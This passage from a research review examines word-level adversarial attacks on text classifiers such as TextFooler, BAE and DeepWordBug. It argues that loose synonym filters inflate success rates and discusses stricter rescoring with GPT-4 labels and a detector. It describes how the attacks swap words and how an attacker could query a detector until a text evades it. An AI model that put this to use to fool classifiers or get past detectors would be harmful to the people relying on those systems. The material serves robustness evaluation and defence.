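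TextFooler and the attacks based on BERT's masked language model start from even worse candidates. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of a word in the counter-fitted space, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one. About 27 of the 30 had no WordNet relation to the original word. Among 30 words that BERT proposed for a blank, an average of 0.08 were synonyms in the right sense and 0.06 were antonyms. WordNet is a strict standard, since a word it doesn't list as a synonym can still fit a sentence, and Chiang and Lee didn't have people rate the unlisted words.

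An attack could still produce good texts if its filters removed the bad candidates. Chiang and Lee tested the usual filters:

- Word similarity removes antonyms and random words well, but barely separates synonyms in the right sense from those in the wrong sense. It also rates other forms of the same word above true synonyms.
- Sentence encoders react mostly to the number of words changed. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even with ten random common words in the text, the score stayed around 0.80 or higher, while many attacks set their threshold at 0.85 or lower.
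- A grammar checker found an average of 0.97 errors in sentences where Chiang and Lee had put 4.37 verbs into a wrong form.

Newer attacks still rely on such measures. *LBA* (2026), an attack that needs only the classifier's final label, defines a high-quality altered text by its fluency, semantic similarity and low share of changed words.

Stricter settings make TextFooler much less successful. Hauser and colleagues made it compare each new version of a text with the original instead of with the previous version, then raised its thresholds. The table gives its success rate against undefended BERT, in percent.

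| TextFooler's settings | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| As implemented in TextAttack | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| Same thresholds, compared with the original text | 25.0 | 49.2 |
| Word similarity at least 0.7, sentence similarity at least 0.90 | 11.6 | 25.2 |
| Word similarity at least 0.8, sentence similarity at least 0.90 | 7.5 | 11.1 |

The first change alone removes 60 points on AG News. The strictest setting probably still allows some bad replacements. It probably also blocks some good ones, because people accepted some substitutions that score below its thresholds. The rates therefore don't estimate how often a valid attack exists, but they do show that most of TextFooler's published success depends on loose limits.

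### A stricter success rate for 19 models

Gupta and colleagues applied a stricter standard to 19 models that they fine-tuned from the RoBERTa, DeBERTa, OPT, GPT-2 and T5 families, with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters. They ran five attacks on each model, using 100 examples from AG News and 100 from MultiNLI (MNLI), an entailment dataset with several genres. TextFooler, BAE and PWWS mainly replace words, TextBugger also edits characters, and DeepWordBug edits only characters.

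They count an attack on a correctly classified text as successful only if three things hold:

1. The classifier gives the altered text a wrong label.
2. The altered text still has the original correct label.
3. A separate detector takes the altered text for a real one.

GPT-4 supplied the correct labels for the altered texts. The detector was a BERT-base model that Gupta and colleagues had trained to tell ordinary training texts from versions altered by TextFooler. A detector that flags everything would bring the success rate to zero, so they also measured false alarms. Their detector flagged 6.6% of ordinary MNLI examples and 0.8% of ordinary news articles.

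When attacks also had to preserve meaning to count as successful, TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%. DeepWordBug lost the least on that dataset, but the share of examples it compromised still fell by 51.5 percentage points.

On MNLI, GPT-4 judged that the correct label had changed in about 40% of the texts altered by three of the attacks and in more than 40% of those altered by BAE. On AG News, the rates ranged from 11% to 32%. The difference makes sense because changing one word can turn an entailment into a contradiction, while a news article usually contains many words that indicate its topic.

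The label check therefore can't account for the whole 89-point drop to 6%. If TextFooler changed the correct label of 40% of the texts that fooled GPT-2 XL, removing them would leave a success rate of about 57%. The detector would then have to catch roughly nine in ten of the remaining texts to bring the rate down to 6%. It would account for 51 of the 89 points, more than the label check.

### How far to trust the detector and GPT-4's labels

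The detector was trained on TextFooler attacks, so it should do well against them. It also detected 40% to 84% of valid MNLI attacks by methods it hadn't been trained on, except BAE, whose attacks it missed more often. On AG News, it detected more than 75% of the attacks from every method except BAE.

However, the attacks searched only for texts that would fool the classifier, and the detector examined the results afterward. A real attacker could query the detector too and keep searching until a text fooled both. This would be harder, but Gupta and colleagues' test can't measure by how much. Testing a defense only against attacks that don't target it can be misleading. Yoo and Qi's adversarially trained BERT resisted nearly all the reviews altered to fool another model, but most direct attacks on it succeeded.

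Hauser and colleagues' defence has the same weakness. They trained BERT on texts with randomly replaced words, then classified eight randomly altered copies of each input and added up the scores. TextFooler's success rate on AG News fell from 85.0% to 3.9%, but the attack had targeted BERT without the random copies. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would face the whole system. SAFER, a similar defence, lost most of its accuracy when Li and colleagues attacked it directly.

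Including a detector in a measure of robustness can also hide a fragile classifier. If a perfect detector screened the inputs, attacks would have a 0% success rate even against a classifier that changes its answer after every harmless synonym swap. That rate would describe how well the whole system is protected, which may be what a spam filter's developer needs, but the classifier itself would be as fragile as before.

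GPT-4's labels introduce a different error, which Gupta and colleagues estimate at 10% to 20%. One of them labelled a sample of altered texts by hand. For TextFooler, GPT-4 agreed with these labels on 80.0% of the MNLI texts and 98.9% of the AG News texts, so the label-change rates are more reliable for AG News than for MNLI. The comparison excluded texts that the annotator found incomprehensible or too ambiguous to label, which made up 35% of TextFooler's MNLI texts and 12% of its AG News texts.

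Random mistakes by GPT-4 would raise the measured rate of label changes, because most texts keep their label and a mistake makes them look changed. If GPT-4 is wrong a fraction $e$ of the time and picks either of the two wrong labels equally often, a true rate $t$ would appear as

$$t\left(1-\frac{e}{2}\right) + (1-t)\,e.$$

A measured 40% would then correspond to a true rate of 35% if $e = 0.1$ and 29% if $e = 0.2$. But many of the texts a person couldn't label are not valid attacks either, so the share of bad MNLI texts could be higher than 40%, even if the share with a clearly different label is lower.

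The stricter rate is also too low in one respect, because TextFooler stops at the first altered text that changes the classifier's answer. If that text is invalid, the rescoring counts the attack as a failure, even though other synonyms might have fooled the classifier without changing the label. Testing this would require an attack that checks the label during its search and continues after an invalid result.

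Attacks that preserve meaning certainly exist. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people changed words in a text while watching how a sentiment classifier responded, and produced many examples that fooled it and kept the original meaning. Their texts were no more natural than those from the best algorithms, but took much less computation to produce.

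### Whether rescoring changes the ranking of models

If invalid texts made up the same share of successes against every model, rescoring would lower all the success rates by the same proportion and leave their order unchanged. The shares probably differ, because some models take more changes to fool. In the 2019 test, TextFooler changed more words to fool BERT than to fool the CNN on every classification dataset. The texts altered to fool BERT were also less similar to their originals, as these average similarity scores from Jin and colleagues show.

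| Dataset | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| IMDB | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Yelp | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| AG News | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Fake | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The scores come from a sentence encoder and mostly reflect the number of changed words, so they don't directly measure how many labels changed. To illustrate the likely effect with an invented figure, suppose each changed word has a 95% chance of leaving the correct label intact. On AG News, TextFooler changed about 6.5 words per article for the CNN and 9.5 for BERT, so 72% of the CNN's altered articles and 61% of BERT's would keep their label. Counting only those articles, the attack's success rate would fall from 98.4% to 71% against the CNN and from 86.7% to 53% against BERT, and BERT's advantage would grow from 12 points to 17.

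Rescoring can widen or narrow the gap between two models, depending on the attack. It narrows the gap for Hsieh and colleagues' one-word attack, which succeeded on 78% of reviews against the LSTM and 50% against BERT. Human raters gave the original label to 52.1% of the altered texts for the LSTM and 68.8% for BERT. Multiplying the two figures for each model gives rescored rates of about 41% for the LSTM and 34% for BERT. BERT stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 28 points to about 6, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 100 reviews.

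There is even less evidence on model size. Gupta and colleagues conclude that scaling alone doesn't make models robust enough, but they base this on other tests, such as sets of slightly different examples with different correct labels. Their rescored attacks are poorly suited to finding an effect of size. With 100 examples, a difference between success rates of 6% and 12% is only about 1.5 standard errors. The same detector also screened the inputs to all 19 models, so the attacks it caught reveal little about the classifiers themselves. In the OPT experiments by Yang and colleagues, the attack replaced a larger share of the words in IMDB reviews when it targeted bigger models, so checking the labels might increase the small advantage of size there.

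Invalid attacks are most likely to distort the comparison between models with and without adversarial training. Fooling a defended model often takes more changes, so more of the remaining successes may be invalid, and the usual score would then understate the benefit of the training. But invalid texts can also make a model seem robust when it is ignoring words that matter. In an example from *TCAB*, an attack changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic" in a negative review, which made the review positive. The usual measure still treats "negative" as the correct answer, so it counts a classifier as fooled if it correctly switches to "positive" and as robust if it doesn't.

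Suppose an attack changes the correct label of 40 out of 100 texts and leaves the label of the other 60 unchanged. A classifier that labels all 100 altered texts correctly would show a 40% attack success rate, while one that never changes its answer would show 0% despite being wrong about 40 texts. Training that penalises every change in output, as in Dong and colleagues' experiment on IMDB, pushes a model towards keeping the same answer even when the correct label has changed.
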